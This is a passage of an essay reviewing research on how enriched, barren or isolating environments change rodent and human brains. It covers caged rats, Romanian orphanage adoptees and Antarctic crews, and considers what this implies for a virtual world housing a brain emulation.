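Vision isn't necessary for this kind of mapping. In *An olfactory virtual reality system for mice*, Radvansky and Dombeck (2018) created a virtual landscape of smells with controlled streams of odour, and found place cells with properties like those in real and visual environments. Walking isn't always necessary either. *Gaze-informed, task-situated representation of space in primate hippocampus during virtual navigation*, a study of monkeys, reports that about half of the recorded cells responded to places without any information from the balance organs or from muscle and joint movement.

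The contents of a virtual world also affect the hippocampus. Bourboulou, Marti and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic control of hippocampal spatial coding resolution by local visual cues*, added virtual objects to parts of a track that mice were exploring. Near the objects, more cells responded to particular places, and each cell responded more consistently and to a smaller area. The mice could approach and pass the objects but could not touch them. These effects changed quickly when the experimenters altered the objects, so they reflect the activity of the existing circuit rather than the growth of new connections.

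Animals can also form memories from virtual experience. Sato, Kawano and colleagues (2017), in *Hippocampus-Dependent Goal Localization by Head-Fixed Mice in Virtual Reality*, trained mice to find a goal on a virtual track. Learning and remembering its location depended on the hippocampus and on Shank2, a protein that helps hold excitatory synapses together. At least one kind of learning that relies on synapses therefore does not require touching real objects.

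### Contact or control?

The observer experiment has two possible explanations. The brain changes may require physical contact, meaning the touch, resistance and weight of objects, along with the sense of moving among them. Or they may require a closed loop, in which what the animal does changes what it senses next. The Berkeley experiments can't show which matters, because the loose rats, even the blind ones, had both, while the observers and the rats at the slide shows had neither.

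Ferchmin and colleagues leaned towards the closed loop when they compared their result with work by Richard Held and Alan Hein, who in 1963 reported an experiment on kittens reared mostly in the dark. In the light, one kitten walked around a striped drum and, through a system of bars, pulled a second kitten along in a small gondola. Both kittens saw much the same things, but only the walking kitten controlled what it saw. It later put out its paws correctly when lowered towards a table, and the passive kitten did not. The passive kitten had also moved through space, so movement without control was not enough to develop this response. However, the experiment tested coordination and did not measure growth of the cortex.

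The virtual-reality results also suggest that the closed loop matters, at least for mapping and learning. They suggest the loop must be consistent too, since rats foraging at random in the harness controlled the scene and still had poor maps. But most of these studies recorded activity during sessions on the apparatus. Activity starts the sequence that changes synapses, so a quieter hippocampus might eventually form fewer connections, but the recordings don't show this.

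A closed loop between action and sensation isn't sufficient either. Rats with the empty plastic box touched real surfaces, and every step changed what they sensed, but they had no problem to solve, and their cortex barely grew. Whichever explanation is right, the animal probably also needs something to learn.

A direct test would put three rats on identical floating balls for two hours a day over a month. The first would steer through a virtual maze that changed daily, the second would watch a recording of the first rat's view, and the third would steer through an empty virtual room. If only the first rat gained cortical weight or synapses, that would be strong evidence that control and learning can change the brain's structure without objects to touch. If none of them did, physical contact would seem more important, though stress from the harness could also explain the result.

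The answer affects what a virtual world would have to provide for a plastic emulation. If physical contact is essential, the builders would have to simulate touch, weight and balance in detail. If a closed loop is enough, a much cruder virtual body might do, as long as the world responded consistently to the emulation's actions and kept presenting new problems. Either way, detailed scenery that the emulation could only watch would be a poor form of enrichment.

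## Does barren housing damage the brain, and does the brain recover?

Most experiments on the cause of the brain differences compared enriched rats with isolated ones, so they cannot show whether enrichment made the cortex heavier than usual or isolation made it lighter. Distinguishing the two requires a third group of rats, and only a loss of weight from isolation would suggest that barren housing does harm.

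### Gains and losses against the colony cage

In four of their 1972 experiments, Diamond and colleagues divided sets of three littermates among the enriched (EC), standard colony (SC) and solitary (IC) cages. Twenty-two sets lived this way from 25 to 55 days of age, and 21 sets from 60 to 90 days. For each strip of cortex, they checked whether the EC or the IC rats' cortical depth differed more from that of the SC rats.

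| Strip of cortex | 25 to 55 days | 60 to 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Near the midline | Enrichment and isolation about equally | Mainly enrichment at the back, both elsewhere |
| Upper side | Mainly isolation | Mainly enrichment at the back, mainly isolation further forward |
| Lower side | Isolation only | Mainly isolation |

In the younger rats, then, the gap came either from isolation or from both conditions, but never mainly from enrichment. In the older rats, enrichment had the larger effect in the occipital cortex. Cortical weights from 53 sets of younger rats and 24 sets of older ones support both conclusions. In the older rats' somesthetic cortex, the depth measurements suggest that the gap came from isolation, but the weights don't support this.

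Diamond and colleagues did not explain why age should matter. The younger rats went into solitary cages straight after weaning, while the older ones had already spent five weeks with cage mates, so isolation may have interrupted more growth in the younger group. With only two experiments at each age, the difference between the age groups could also be partly due to chance.

The lower side of the cortex includes the area for hearing, and the IC cages stood in a quiet room. Diamond and colleagues suggested that this area was thinner in IC rats because it had received less sound. If so, quiet contributed more to the thinning there than living alone did. Lack of space is an unlikely cause, because three colony rats shared a cage about the same size as the one each IC rat had to itself.

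How rats from standard colony cages compare with enriched and isolated rats also depends on the learning test. Rosenzweig and colleagues note that in one maze, the Lashley III, colony rats made about as many errors as isolated rats, and enriched rats did better than both. On a visual test that periodically reversed the correct choice, colony rats did as well as enriched rats, and only isolated rats did worse. The maze results alone would suggest that isolation does no harm, while the visual test alone would suggest that enrichment has no benefit.

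### Is the standard cage normal?

A comparison with SC rats shows which group's brains differ from those of rats in the colony cage, but the colony cage may itself be abnormal. The essay *Unbridle biomedical research from the laboratory cage* argues that captivity alters how animals develop, and notes that even a modest addition to a standard cage changes the brain. *Lab life, seasons and chromosome fusions affect non-cell-autonomously proliferation and neurogenesis* treats wild mice as the control group and laboratory mice as the animals that may have changed.

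Bengoetxea and colleagues trace the idea that barren housing harms the brain back to Darwin, who reported that caged domestic animals had smaller brains than wild ones. But domestic animals have also been selectively bred for generations, so his comparison can't isolate the effect of the cage. A better test is to raise some littermates from a laboratory strain outdoors and the rest in cages.

The Berkeley group's outdoor pit was a test of this kind, and its effect was largest in the occipital cortex. In four experiments with 47 rats in each condition, Rosenzweig and colleagues found that this region weighed 11.2% more in pit rats and 6.0% more in enriched rats than in isolated rats. The pit rats had the lightest bodies, 10% lighter than those of the isolated rats, so larger body size doesn't explain their heavier cortex.

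On this measure, rats in the enriched cage were only about halfway between rats housed alone and rats in the outdoor pit (6.0 / 11.2 ≈ 0.54). These experiments had no colony-cage group, but colony rats usually fall between isolated and enriched ones, so they would probably have been even further from the pit rats. "Enriched" housing therefore looks more like a partial return to normal than an addition to it. The pit still differed from the wild, because it had a wire roof and the experimenters supplied food and water. The pit rats also had no advantage in the Lashley III maze, despite their heavier cortex.

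More recent experiments have moved laboratory mice into fields. Savage and Tremblay (2019), in *Studying Laboratory Mice*, describe one in which groups of 11 or 12 mice lived for about three weeks in outdoor enclosures of 180 square metres, while others stayed five to a cage. The outdoor mice had about 1,500 times as much ground each, dug their own burrows and could forage for seeds, berries and insects. They had more young neurons in the hippocampus than the caged mice. They also had fewer microglia, the brain's immune cells, which remove dying neurons and some synapses.

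The outdoor mice did no better than the caged ones on a test of remembering where objects had been. The experimenters had infected some mice in both settings with parasitic worms, and the infected outdoor mice showed more signs of anxiety than the uninfected ones. Savage and Tremblay warn that diet, gut microbes, weather, exercise and unpredictable stress all changed at once, so the extra neurons can't be attributed to a richer environment alone.

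Zipple, Loflin and Kuo (2025), in *Transfer to a naturalistic setting restructures fear responses in laboratory mice*, tested mice in the elevated plus maze, a raised cross with two walled arms and two open ones. A single session in the maze leaves a caged mouse with a lasting fear response. Moving adult mice to a large field enclosure prevented this response from developing and restored the original level of anxiety in mice that already had it. According to NDTV's *Researchers Release Dozens Of Laboratory Mice Into The Wild. This Happens Next*, the study used 44 mice and the change took a week. So a reaction that researchers had treated as typical of mice seems to depend on the cage. The study measured behaviour but not brain tissue, so it can't show whether the mice's connections changed too.

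The evidence that the standard laboratory cage is abnormally poor is fairly strong for cortical weight in laboratory rats, but much weaker for the production of new neurons. When Hauser, Klaus and colleagues (2009) brought wild wood mice into laboratory housing, neurogenesis did not fall (*No effect of running and laboratory housing on adult hippocampal neurogenesis*).

### Missing growth or lost tissue

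An isolated rat with a thin cortex may have lost tissue or never grown it, since rats are still developing at weaning. Researchers can't weigh the same brain twice, but they could kill some littermates on the first day of the experiment and use their brains as a baseline. Isolated rats that ended up with less cortex than the baseline group would have lost tissue, while those with more than the baseline but less than rats housed together would have grown too little. The three-way comparison of 1972 had no such baseline, so "the effect of isolation" could mean either.

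DNA measurements make it unlikely that a month of isolation kills brain cells. Nearly every cell nucleus holds the same amount of DNA, so the total DNA in a piece of tissue gives a rough count of its cells. In the 1977 experiments of Rosenzweig and colleagues, the enriched rats' occipital cortex weighed 6.1% more than the isolated rats' but had 7.5% less DNA per milligram. Its total DNA was about 98% of the isolated rats' (1.061 × 0.925 ≈ 0.98), so the isolated rats apparently had about as many cells in a smaller volume. This count can't separate neurons from glia.

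Another laboratory found a difference in the opposite direction. Rosenzweig and colleagues cite a study by Welch and others in which rats that had lived in groups for a year had 6.1% less total brain DNA than isolated rats. Welch's team suggested that stress or heavy stimulation might speed up the loss of neurons with age. The Berkeley group did not see this in its own, much shorter experiments.

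Myelin, the fatty sheathing that speeds signals along axons, offers a more direct test because researchers can isolate animals that are already adult. Glial cells called oligodendrocytes make it. In 2012, researchers at Mount Sinai School of Medicine in New York reported on adult mice that had lived alone for eight weeks. They measured the myelin with the g-ratio:

g = diameter of the axon ÷ diameter of the axon with its sheath

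A higher ratio means a thinner sheath. In the prefrontal cortex, the ratio averaged 0.876 in isolated mice and 0.810 in group-housed mice. For axons of equal width, that makes the isolated mice's sheaths about 40% thinner. The researchers measured more than 300 axons per group, but from only about three animals per group, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Isolated mice also spent less time near an unfamiliar mouse, 69 seconds compared with 87 for group-housed mice.

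The effect was local, in that the same isolation did not thin the myelin of the corpus callosum, which lies beneath the cortex. *White Matter Plasticity in the Adult Brain*, the review that notes this, also describes the evidence on how enrichment affects adult white matter as mixed. In one study, two months of enrichment in young adult rats increased the area of unmyelinated axons and glia in the corpus callosum. In another, four months in older rats increased the volume of myelinated fibres.

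Even in these adult mice, the thinner sheaths may reflect myelin that never formed rather than myelin that was lost. The prefrontal cortex goes on adding myelin in adulthood, and the Mount Sinai team proposed that isolation had stalled this process. The team found no myelin debris, no dying cells and about the normal number of oligodendrocytes, but the nuclei of those cells looked immature. Again, a baseline group would have helped to distinguish loss from missing growth.

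The harm isolation does to young mice is more clearly a failure to develop. Also in 2012, Makinodan, Gabriel Corfas and colleagues studied mice that had lived alone for two weeks after weaning at 21 days. Live Science's *Mystery of How Social Isolation Messes with Brain Solved* explains that other mice of the same age lived four to an ordinary cage or in an enriched one. At 50 days, the isolated mice did poorly on tests of sociability and working memory, while both other groups did well, so ordinary company was enough to prevent these deficits. The isolated mice also had thinner myelin in the prefrontal cortex, and isolation at a later age did not have the same effect.

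That last finding suggests a critical period, which is hard to reconcile with the adult results from Mount Sinai. *Analysis of the influences of social isolation on cognition* reports a similar reduction in a myelin protein in the prefrontal cortex whether isolation began in adolescence or adulthood. Isolation may affect mice at both ages but affect young mice more.

Laboratories also disagree about whether isolated mice have fewer oligodendrocytes. The two 2012 studies found about the same number as in group-housed mice. Later measurements in the research database ZFIN, from nine mice per group, show that isolated mice had about 31% fewer cells with an oligodendrocyte marker in one layer of the prefrontal cortex. If that figure is right, early isolation may reduce the number of cells that can make myelin as well as the amount each one makes.

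### Does the brain recover?

After eight weeks alone, some of the adult mice in the Mount Sinai study lived in groups for four weeks. Their social behaviour and the activity of their myelin genes returned to normal. The researchers did not report measuring the sheaths again, so the recovery of the myelin itself is an inference.

In the 2012 experiment, housing the young mice with others again did not restore their myelin, but their new companions had been isolated too. *Effects of the mode of re-socialization after juvenile social isolation* (Makinodan, Ikawa and colleagues, 2017) tested whether the companions' history mattered. The team isolated male mice from 21 to 35 days of age, then housed each one until day 65 with three littermates that had either also been isolated or had always lived together.

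Mice that joined other isolated mice still had thin myelin and were less sociable than controls. Those that joined normally raised littermates had myelin about as thick as the controls' and were just as sociable. But their prefrontal cortex still responded less strongly than normal to a strange mouse on two measures of activity. The myelin comparison used only three mice per group, though the sociability test used 12 to 16. Even so, the recovery among mice housed with normally raised littermates is a good reason to distrust the word "irreversible" in this literature.

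Drugs may also help. *Quetiapine Modulates Histone Methylation Status in Oligodendroglia and Rescues Adolescent Behavioral Alterations* reports that isolated mice treated with quetiapine, an antipsychotic, had more myelin protein in the prefrontal cortex than untreated isolated mice, so their cells could evidently still make myelin.

Cortical weight can recover even after 300 days of isolation, which is more than a third of a laboratory rat's usual life. Cummins, Walsh and Budtz-Olsen (1973), in *Environmentally-induced Changes in the Brains of Elderly Rats*, objected that the evidence for brain-weight differences peaking at 30 days came from housing periods of at most 160 days. According to Rosenzweig and Bennett, the 1973 experiment showed that rats isolated for 300 days had a lighter cortex than enriched rats, but that a few weeks of training and testing in a Hebb-type maze could overcome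 the deficit. Similar weight doesn't prove that the rats had the same connections, since a rat that learns mazes late may build different ones from a rat that grew up with toys.

Rosenzweig and Bennett pair this result with the finding that isolated rats tend to catch up on learning tests. They also describe hand-raised birds of a food-storing species, whose hippocampus grows to its typical size only if they get to hide food and find it again. Researchers gave different groups that experience at 35, 60 or 115 days after hatching. The hippocampus grew in all of them, so a delay of nearly three months did not prevent the growth.

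The visual system recovers less readily, and its recovery depends on the kind of deprivation. Distorted input can apparently do more lasting harm than no input. Bengoetxea and colleagues write that rearing an animal in the dark leaves its visual cortex immature, but that later visual experience can still change it. Sewing the eyelids shut lets diffuse light through and makes the signals from the two eyes interact abnormally, which causes irreversible defects.

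Enriched housing can also partly make up for brain damage. Rosenzweig and colleagues removed part of the occipital cortex from rats about 30 days old, then housed them for 90 days in colony cages, in large groups without objects, or in the enriched condition. The brain-damaged rats from the enriched condition made almost as few errors in the maze as intact rats from either of the other two conditions. The missing cortex had not grown back, so the rats must have learned to solve the problems with what remained. A good test score therefore doesn't show that a brain has recovered its structure.

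### How long do the gains last?

If an isolated brain can catch up when its housing improves, an enriched one might lose its gains when its housing gets worse. In 1974 the Berkeley group tested this by moving enriched rats to solitary cages. The rats lost some of their extra cortical weight, but those that had spent longer in the enriched cage kept more of it.

Added connections between neurons seem to last longer than added brain weight. Greenough's laboratory reported in 1986 that rats kept in enriched housing for 30 days after weaning still had most of their extra dendritic branching after another 30 days housed alone. In 1997 Jeffrey Kleim, Greenough and colleagues found that adult rats still had the synapses they had gained in the cerebellum from acrobatic training four weeks after the training stopped.

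One possible explanation is that the extra weight includes blood vessels, glia and water, which may adjust quickly to the tissue's activity, while branches and synapses that store something useful stay in place. But these experiments lasted only about a month after the change, and a laboratory rat can live for two years or more. They show that moving rats to a bare cage doesn't quickly reverse the gains from enrichment, but not that the gains are permanent.

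### When less tissue is normal

Even a real loss of connections isn't necessarily damage. Young brains make more synapses than they keep, and normal development eliminates the surplus. Bengoetxea and colleagues list this pruning among the events of the critical period in the part of a rodent's cortex that responds to its whiskers. In people, synapse density in the frontal cortex peaks in childhood and falls through adolescence, while reasoning and self-control improve.

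Too little pruning of synapses can be harmful. In 2014 Yang Zhan, Cornelius Gross and colleagues studied mice whose microglia lacked a receptor for signals from neurons, a defect that delays synapse removal in early life. As adults, these mice had weaker communication between brain regions and were less sociable.

This makes the synapse counts from isolated rats harder to interpret. Which connections survive depends partly on use, so a rat in a bare cage may have fewer synapses because normal pruning removed connections that were of little use there. Its brain would then suit the cage reasonably well, and the rat would be at a disadvantage only when it had to do something else, such as solve a maze. The experiments on recovery suggest that it could often still learn.

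A brain with less tissue can be more changeable. *Adolescent oligodendrogenesis and myelination restrict experience-dependent neuronal plasticity in adult visual cortex* (2023) describes mice in which researchers had blocked the formation of myelin during adolescence. As adults, the mice had fewer spines in the visual cortex, but those spines came and went faster. When the researchers covered one eye, the cortex became less responsive to it, as it does in adolescent mice, while the response stayed stable in normal adults. The added plasticity therefore made the cortex less able to preserve an existing response. Experience affects this trade-off too, since *Oligodendrocytes and myelin limit neuronal plasticity in visual cortex* reports that what adolescent mice see changes how fast their oligodendrocytes, the cells that make myelin, mature.

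The common shrew's whole brain shrinks every winter. Shrews do not hibernate and must eat almost constantly, so a smaller brain probably saves energy when food is scarce. Javier Lázaro, Dina Dechmann and colleagues repeatedly caught the same wild shrews and X-rayed their skulls. They reported in 2017 that the braincase shrank by about 15% on average by winter and then regrew by about 9% in spring. Brain scans published in 2025 indicate that the shrews' brain cells lose water in winter but do not die.

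A winter shrew's smaller brain wouldn't be considered brain damage, because the change is seasonal, largely reversible and probably helps the animal survive. But it may still have a drawback. Lázaro's group reported in 2018 that, in a learning task, winter shrews travelled farther to find food than summer juveniles or spring adults whose brains had regrown.

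## Do deprivation and isolation change human brains?

A human emulation would start from a human brain, so it matters how far the results from caged rodents apply to people. Researchers can't randomly assign people to months in a bare room and then dissect their brains, so the closest evidence comes from children who spent their early years in orphanages and adults who spent a winter in Antarctica. Researchers studied both groups with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which can measure the size of brain regions in living people but cannot show individual synapses.

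### The Romanian adoptees

When the Ceaușescu regime fell in Romania in 1989, the outside world learned that many children were living in state orphanages with few toys and very little contact with caregivers. They spent much of their time confined to cots and often went hungry. British families adopted some of them, and researchers have followed that group ever since.

Mackes, Golm and colleagues (2020), in *Early childhood deprivation is associated with alterations in adult brain structure*, scanned 67 of these adoptees when they were 23 to 28 years old. Most had entered an orphanage in their first weeks of life, so their age on arrival in Britain, between 3 and 41 months, indicated how long they had lived in one. The comparison group was 21 adults of similar age who had been adopted within Britain before they were six months old.

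The Romanian adoptees' brains were 8.6% smaller on average, more than 20 years after they had left the orphanages. Each extra month of deprivation was associated with a further reduction of 3 cubic centimetres, or 0.27%. If that trend is linear, someone adopted at 41 months would have a brain about 10% smaller than someone adopted at 3 months (38 × 0.27% ≈ 10%). The trend is better evidence than the group difference, because national differences in head size can't explain a pattern among the Romanians.

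Hunger might partly explain why children who were deprived for longer had smaller brains as adults. About 69% of the children were severely underweight on arrival. Mackes and colleagues concluded that poor nutrition was unlikely to be the cause, because a child's weight at adoption did not significantly predict adult brain volume. But the result was close to significant (P = 0.06) in a sample of about 60, and weight is a crude measure of diet. When the researchers adjusted for adult height, the standardised slope for length of deprivation fell from −0.31 to −0.20. The slope was still significant, but stunted growth of the whole body may account for part of the link.

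Selection may also be a problem. Children who stayed longer did not have lower birth weights or more of the gene variants associated with a small skull, but they may have differed in ways that no one recorded. Only about two-fifths of the original adoptees contributed usable scans. The Berkeley group could stress rats without isolating them, but these children experienced stress and lack of stimulation together, so the effects of the two can't be separated.

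Some details don't match the rodent work. Once Mackes and colleagues allowed for total brain size, the adoptees' hippocampus was no smaller than expected. Part of the right temporal lobe was relatively large, and adoptees in whom it was larger had fewer symptoms of attention deficit disorder, so the enlargement may be a form of compensation. The adoptees' average IQ was 11 points below that of the British group, and those with smaller brains tended to score lower. Yet by adulthood, most of the wider group of adoptees had recovered from marked childhood impairments and scored in the normal range.

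White matter consists mainly of bundles of axons. Mackes, Mehta and colleagues (2022), in *A Prospective Study of the Impact of Severe Childhood Deprivation on Brain*, found that many of these bundles were smaller in 59 of the adoptees than in the British group. But the way water moved along the fibres, an indirect sign of their internal organisation, did not differ between the groups. Deprivation may never have affected that organisation, or the organisation may have returned to normal during two decades of family life.

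### Random assignment in Bucharest

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project could deal with selection more directly. It began in 2001 with 136 children, about 22 months old on average, from six Romanian institutions. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* describes how the researchers drew names from a hat to decide which children would join specially trained foster families and which would stay in institutional care. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* reports that each group had 68 children and that the groups did not differ at the outset in height, weight, head size or development. Another 72 children, who had always lived with their own families, were the comparison group.

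The researchers did not prevent any child from leaving an institution later. According to *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression*, by about age 12 the children had spent from 4% to 100% of their lives in institutions. Many in the "institutional" group had moved to families by then, so comparing the two groups probably understates the effect of staying.

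The first scans, at about nine years of age, seemed to show partial recovery. In *Variation in neural development as a result of exposure to institutionalization*, Sheridan, Fox and colleagues (2012) found that both the foster group and the children who had stayed in institutional care had less cortical grey matter, the tissue that holds the cell bodies and most synapses, than children who had never lived in an institution. White matter volume was lower only in the children who had stayed in institutional care. The foster group did not differ from the family-raised children on this measure, which the researchers took as a sign of catching up.

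That catch-up is less clear in later scans. Sheridan, Mukerji and colleagues scanned 41 children from each randomised group at about age 16 (*Early deprivation alters structural brain development from middle childhood to adolescence*, 2022). Assignment to foster care had no significant effect on grey-matter, white-matter or total brain volume. The foster-care group had more white matter, but the difference was small enough to be chance in a sample of this size. The two groups combined had brain volumes 2.5 to 5.5% below those of 33 family-raised teenagers.

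The random assignment therefore can't show that institutions caused the overall deficit, because it determined only which children left them. The children who entered institutions may already have differed from those who didn't. Sheridan and colleagues had screened out children with obvious genetic or prenatal problems, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Random assignment to foster care did affect the thickness of the cortex, but in the opposite direction from enriched housing in rats. Between ages 9 and 16, parts of the prefrontal cortex thinned more in the foster children than in those who had stayed in institutional care, and by 16 the foster group had a thinner cortex in two frontal areas. The cortex normally thins in adolescence, and the family-raised teenagers also had a thinner cortex in similar places, so the foster children seem to have developed more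 typically. A thicker cortex is evidently not a reliable sign of better surroundings across ages and species.

In these comparisons, only 23 foster children and 27 from institutional care had scans at both ages, and the hospital had changed scanners in between. Foster care also changed food, stress, conversation and affection at once, so random assignment can't show which of them mattered. Lurie, Gruhn and colleagues (2025) partly addressed this in *Caregiving Quality and Adolescent Cortical Structure*, finding that the quality of care in early childhood statistically accounted for some of the effect of foster care on the thickness of one frontal area.

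Foster care also improved cognitive ability, and Humphreys, King and colleagues (2022) report in *Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains* that the benefit was still present at 18. The children did better on cognitive tests even though their brains were not measurably larger, which is another reason not to treat the brain's volume as a measure of how well it works.

### Fourteen months in Antarctica

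Adults who winter at a polar station already have developed brains when their surroundings become monotonous. In 2019 Alexander Stahn, Simone Kühn and colleagues reported on five men and four women who spent 14 months at Neumayer III, a German station on the Antarctic coast. They were cut off from the outside world for nine of those months, with almost no daylight in winter and little privacy, according to the Max Planck Society's *How extreme environmental conditions affect the human brain* (2019). Nine people who stayed at home took the same tests.

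Stahn and Kühn (2021) report in *Brains in space* that the dentate gyrus, where new neurons form in adult rodents, lost 7.2% of its volume relative to the control group. Blood levels of the growth factor BDNF had fallen after the first quarter of the expedition. They were down by 45% and had not recovered six weeks after it ended. People who lost more volume in the dentate gyrus also did worse on tests of spatial thinking and of resolving conflicting responses, but performance on some other tests did not decline.

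According to the medical news site the limbic, only eight of the nine had MRI scans. The standard error on the 7.2% was 3 percentage points, so the real loss could be anywhere from about 1% to 13%. The volume change also accounted for 87% of the variation in spatial performance, but with so few people, this remarkably close fit may be largely due to chance. BDNF in blood is only an indirect measure of BDNF in the brain. Stahn advised caution because the sample was small. He suggested that such conditions might reduce the production of new neurons, but researchers haven't settled how many new neurons human adults make, and the scans could not count them.

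In a larger study from 2025, Mathias Basner, David Roalf and colleagues scanned 25 people from two crews who spent about a year at Concordia, a French-Italian station on the Antarctic plateau. The Week's *Brain scans reveal changes due to exposure to extreme conditions affect physiology* (2025) reports that the team scanned them before the mission, immediately afterwards and five months later, and compared them with 25 people who had not gone. According to the review *Sensory Deprivation and the Brain*, grey matter had shrunk in the hippocampus, the temporal and parietal lobes, and the pallidum, a structure deep in the brain that helps control movement.

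Basner told the University of Pennsylvania's medical news service that most of these changes had reversed by the last scan (Horvath 2025, *Measuring the impact of loneliness and social isolation on our brains*). The Concordia study partly replicates the Neumayer one. The hippocampus shrank in both, but the Concordia findings cover broader areas and don't specifically confirm the 7% loss in the dentate gyrus. The last Neumayer scan came only six weeks after the expedition, so the loss there may have been temporary too. Recovery within months would fit the evidence from isolated adult mice.

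### Cold, darkness and bad sleep

These people faced other hardships besides isolation. *Sleep in Isolated, Confined, and Extreme (ICE)* reports that sleep grew steadily shorter over the year in 63 people who wintered at Neumayer between 2008 and 2014. The body clock also drifts without normal daylight. *The role of circadian phase in sleep and performance* reports that, in another group of Antarctic expeditioners, almost a fifth of sleep episodes came at the wrong time for the person's body clock and were more than an hour shorter than the others.

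Stahn and Kühn cite evidence linking long-term sleep loss to a smaller hippocampus, so poor sleep might account for some of the shrinkage attributed to loneliness or boredom. Crew members at Concordia who slept better lost less volume, which fits this explanation. *Exercise and physiological monitoring in isolated, confined and extreme environments* reports that those who trained consistently also showed smaller changes. But crew members chose how much to exercise, and coping well may have led some to sleep and train more. The thin air at Concordia, which is 3,230 metres above sea level, may also have affected the results.

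Selection probably biases the results in the other direction here, because the Concordia crews had passed medical and psychological screening. Less resilient people might react more strongly to the same winter.

The Mars-500 experiment in Moscow shut a small crew in a mock spacecraft for 520 days, without the cold, polar night or altitude of Antarctica. *A review of alterations to the brain during spaceflight* reports changes in the fine structure of the white matter near the junction of the right temporal and parietal lobes. The researchers attributed these changes to the cramped and unstimulating surroundings. Confinement may therefore be enough to alter an adult brain, but the experiment had only one crew, and the change was in a different tissue from the one that shrank in Antarctica.

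### Which group is closer to a scanned adult?

Builders of a human emulation would presumably copy an adult, so the orphanage studies are a poor model, even though they found the larger and longer-lasting differences. Infants in institutions miss experiences while their brains are still growing, whereas a scanned adult would already have language, memories and a fully grown cortex.

*Mechanisms of neuroplasticity linking early adversity to depression* explains that experience has unusually strong and lasting effects during a sensitive period, and that hardship outside that period may have much weaker effects. There is some evidence of such timing in ordinary families. In *Relation of Childhood Home Environment to Cortical Thickness in Late Adolescence* (Avants, Hackman and colleagues, 2015), the amount of stimulation in a child's home at age 4 predicted cortical thickness in the late teens,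 but the amount at age 8 did not. The data on adoptees can't separate the effect of timing from that of duration, because the children all entered the orphanages at about the same age, so those who left later were deprived both for longer and until a later age.

Polar crews are closer to the case of a scanned adult, but their deprivation was mild. They had colleagues, demanding work, real objects to handle and a date for going home. Compared with the housing in the Berkeley experiments, a station in winter is more like a crowded colony cage than solitary housing. The losses in Antarctica are therefore a poor guide to how much an adult brain would change with no company and nothing to do. Some of them may also come from bad sleep or thin air, which a virtual world need not reproduce.

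### What a scan can't show about synapses

Even a precise MRI result would not show what had happened to the connections between neurons. A typical scan records one brightness value for each cube of brain about a millimetre across, and a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex holds hundreds of millions of synapses. Software uses the brightness values to estimate where grey matter ends and how much there is.

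Synapses also take up little room. *Rethinking schizophrenia in the context of normal neurodevelopment* cites an estimate that they fill about 6% of cortical grey matter, compared with 64% for neurons, 12.5% for glia and 17% for the spaces between cells. If a region lost one synapse in five and nothing else changed, it would shrink by only about 1.2% (0.2 × 6%), which small studies could easily miss. If the same proportions hold in the dentate gyrus, even losing every synapse would not produce the 7.2% reduction at Neumayer, so dendrites, cell bodies, glia or water must have changed as well, or instead.

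An apparent change in brain volume on an MRI scan may not be a change in the size of the tissue. Asan, Falfán-Melgoza and colleagues (2021), in *Cellular correlates of gray matter volume changes in magnetic resonance morphometry*, scanned mice three times over 12 weeks and photographed their cell nuclei through a microscope. Expansion or shrinkage of the tissue explained 13% of the variation in the MRI measure, and adding the density of the cells and the size of their nuclei raised this to only 36%.

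Asan and colleagues did not count synapses. The review *Neuroimaging in schizophrenia* searched for studies that had measured grey-matter volume and both sides of the synapse in the same animal, and found none. Without that comparison, no one can convert a percentage from a human scan into a number of connections gained or lost. The thinning in the Bucharest teenagers may well reflect the normal pruning of synapses, as Sheridan and colleagues suggest, but that is an inference from other research on adolescence.

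## Are animals in barren housing worse off?

To find out whether barren housing is bad for animals, researchers need evidence other than brain measurements, such as what animals choose, how they react to ambiguous signals and how long they live. Even an exact synapse count would not show whether an animal was suffering, and a rat with a thin cortex might be frightened, bored or comfortable.

Most of this evidence comes from animal welfare science. Welfare researchers and neuroscientists have mostly measured different things in different animals, so it is hard to tell whether brain changes are correlated with welfare.

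### What animals will work for

The simplest test is to give an animal a choice of cages. Cait, Cait and colleagues (2022), in *Conventional laboratory housing increases morbidity and mortality in research rodents*, cite evidence that rats and mice prefer cages with nesting material to bare ones, and large enriched cages to conventional ones. But a preference can be slight, and the less preferred cage may not harm the animal.

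Demand tests measure how strongly an animal prefers something by making it work for it, then increasing the work required. *Housing conditions affect rat responses to two types of ambiguity* (Parker, Paul and colleagues, 2014) mentions an earlier test in which rats preferred a lever that gave two food pellets to one that gave a single pellet, even when the larger reward took 13 times as many presses. Researchers have tested preferences for housing in the same way. Cait and colleagues cite mice that crossed electrified grids to reach a running wheel, and report that mice may push weights heavier than themselves to get into an enriched cage.

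These tests are good evidence that wheels, nests and room to explore matter to rodents, because the animals give up something else to get them. They are weaker evidence that the animals suffer without these things, since an animal may work hard for a treat it would not miss, or for rich food that later makes it ill.

The things animals value may also differ from the things that change the cortex. A mouse values nesting material partly because a nest keeps it warm, but it has much less to learn from a nest than from a maze.

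### Judging an ambiguous signal

Anxious and depressed people tend to interpret ambiguous events unfavourably. In 2004 Harding, Paul and Mendl based a test for rats on this finding. They taught rats to press a lever for food after one tone, and to avoid a burst of noise after another tone by not pressing it. They then played tones of intermediate pitch. A rat that pressed the lever was acting as if it expected food. Researchers call this response "optimistic", without assuming that the rat feels optimism as a person would.

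Some of the nine rats lived in unpredictable housing, where the experimenters might tilt the cage, leave the bedding damp or introduce an unfamiliar rat. These rats were slower than those in stable housing to press the lever after the food tone and the intermediate tones closest to it. They ate as readily and were just as active, so differences in appetite or activity probably don't explain the delay. But the experiment compared unpredictable housing with stable housing, so it doesn't directly show that a barren cage makes rats pessimistic.

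Parker and colleagues gave eight of 16 rats a similar treatment and got the opposite result. They taught the rats to press one lever after a tone that signalled two pellets and another lever after a tone that signalled one. More than two weeks into the treatment, the rats in stable cages had become less likely to choose the two-pellet lever after ambiguous tones, while the disrupted rats had hardly changed. The rats in stable cages also kept farther from an unfamiliar object. The researchers suggested that the disrupted rats had got used to mild upsets, and that the stable cages might have been monotonous. This explanation would support the case against barren housing, but they proposed it only after the result contradicted their prediction.

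Brydges (2011) tested enrichment itself and found that it made rats respond more optimistically. *Happy hamsters?* (Bethell and Koyama, 2015) found the same effect in hamsters for slightly ambiguous signals, but not for truly ambiguous ones, where one might expect mood to matter most.

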